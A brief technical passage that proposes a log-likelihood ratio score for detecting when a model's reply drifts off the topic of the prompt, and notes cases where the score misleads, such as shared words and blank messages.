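An output check for topic drift has to include the prompt. One option is to compare the reply's probability with and without it:

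$$\frac1N\log_2\frac{L(y\mid x)}{L(y\mid\text{empty})}$$

A score near zero means the prompt made the reply barely more likely, as we would expect if the expert had ignored a question about tenancy. This measure would need testing, because the word "deposit" could also make the copper paragraph more likely. For a blank message, the two probabilities are identical, so the score is always zero, even when the reply is a sensible clarifying question.
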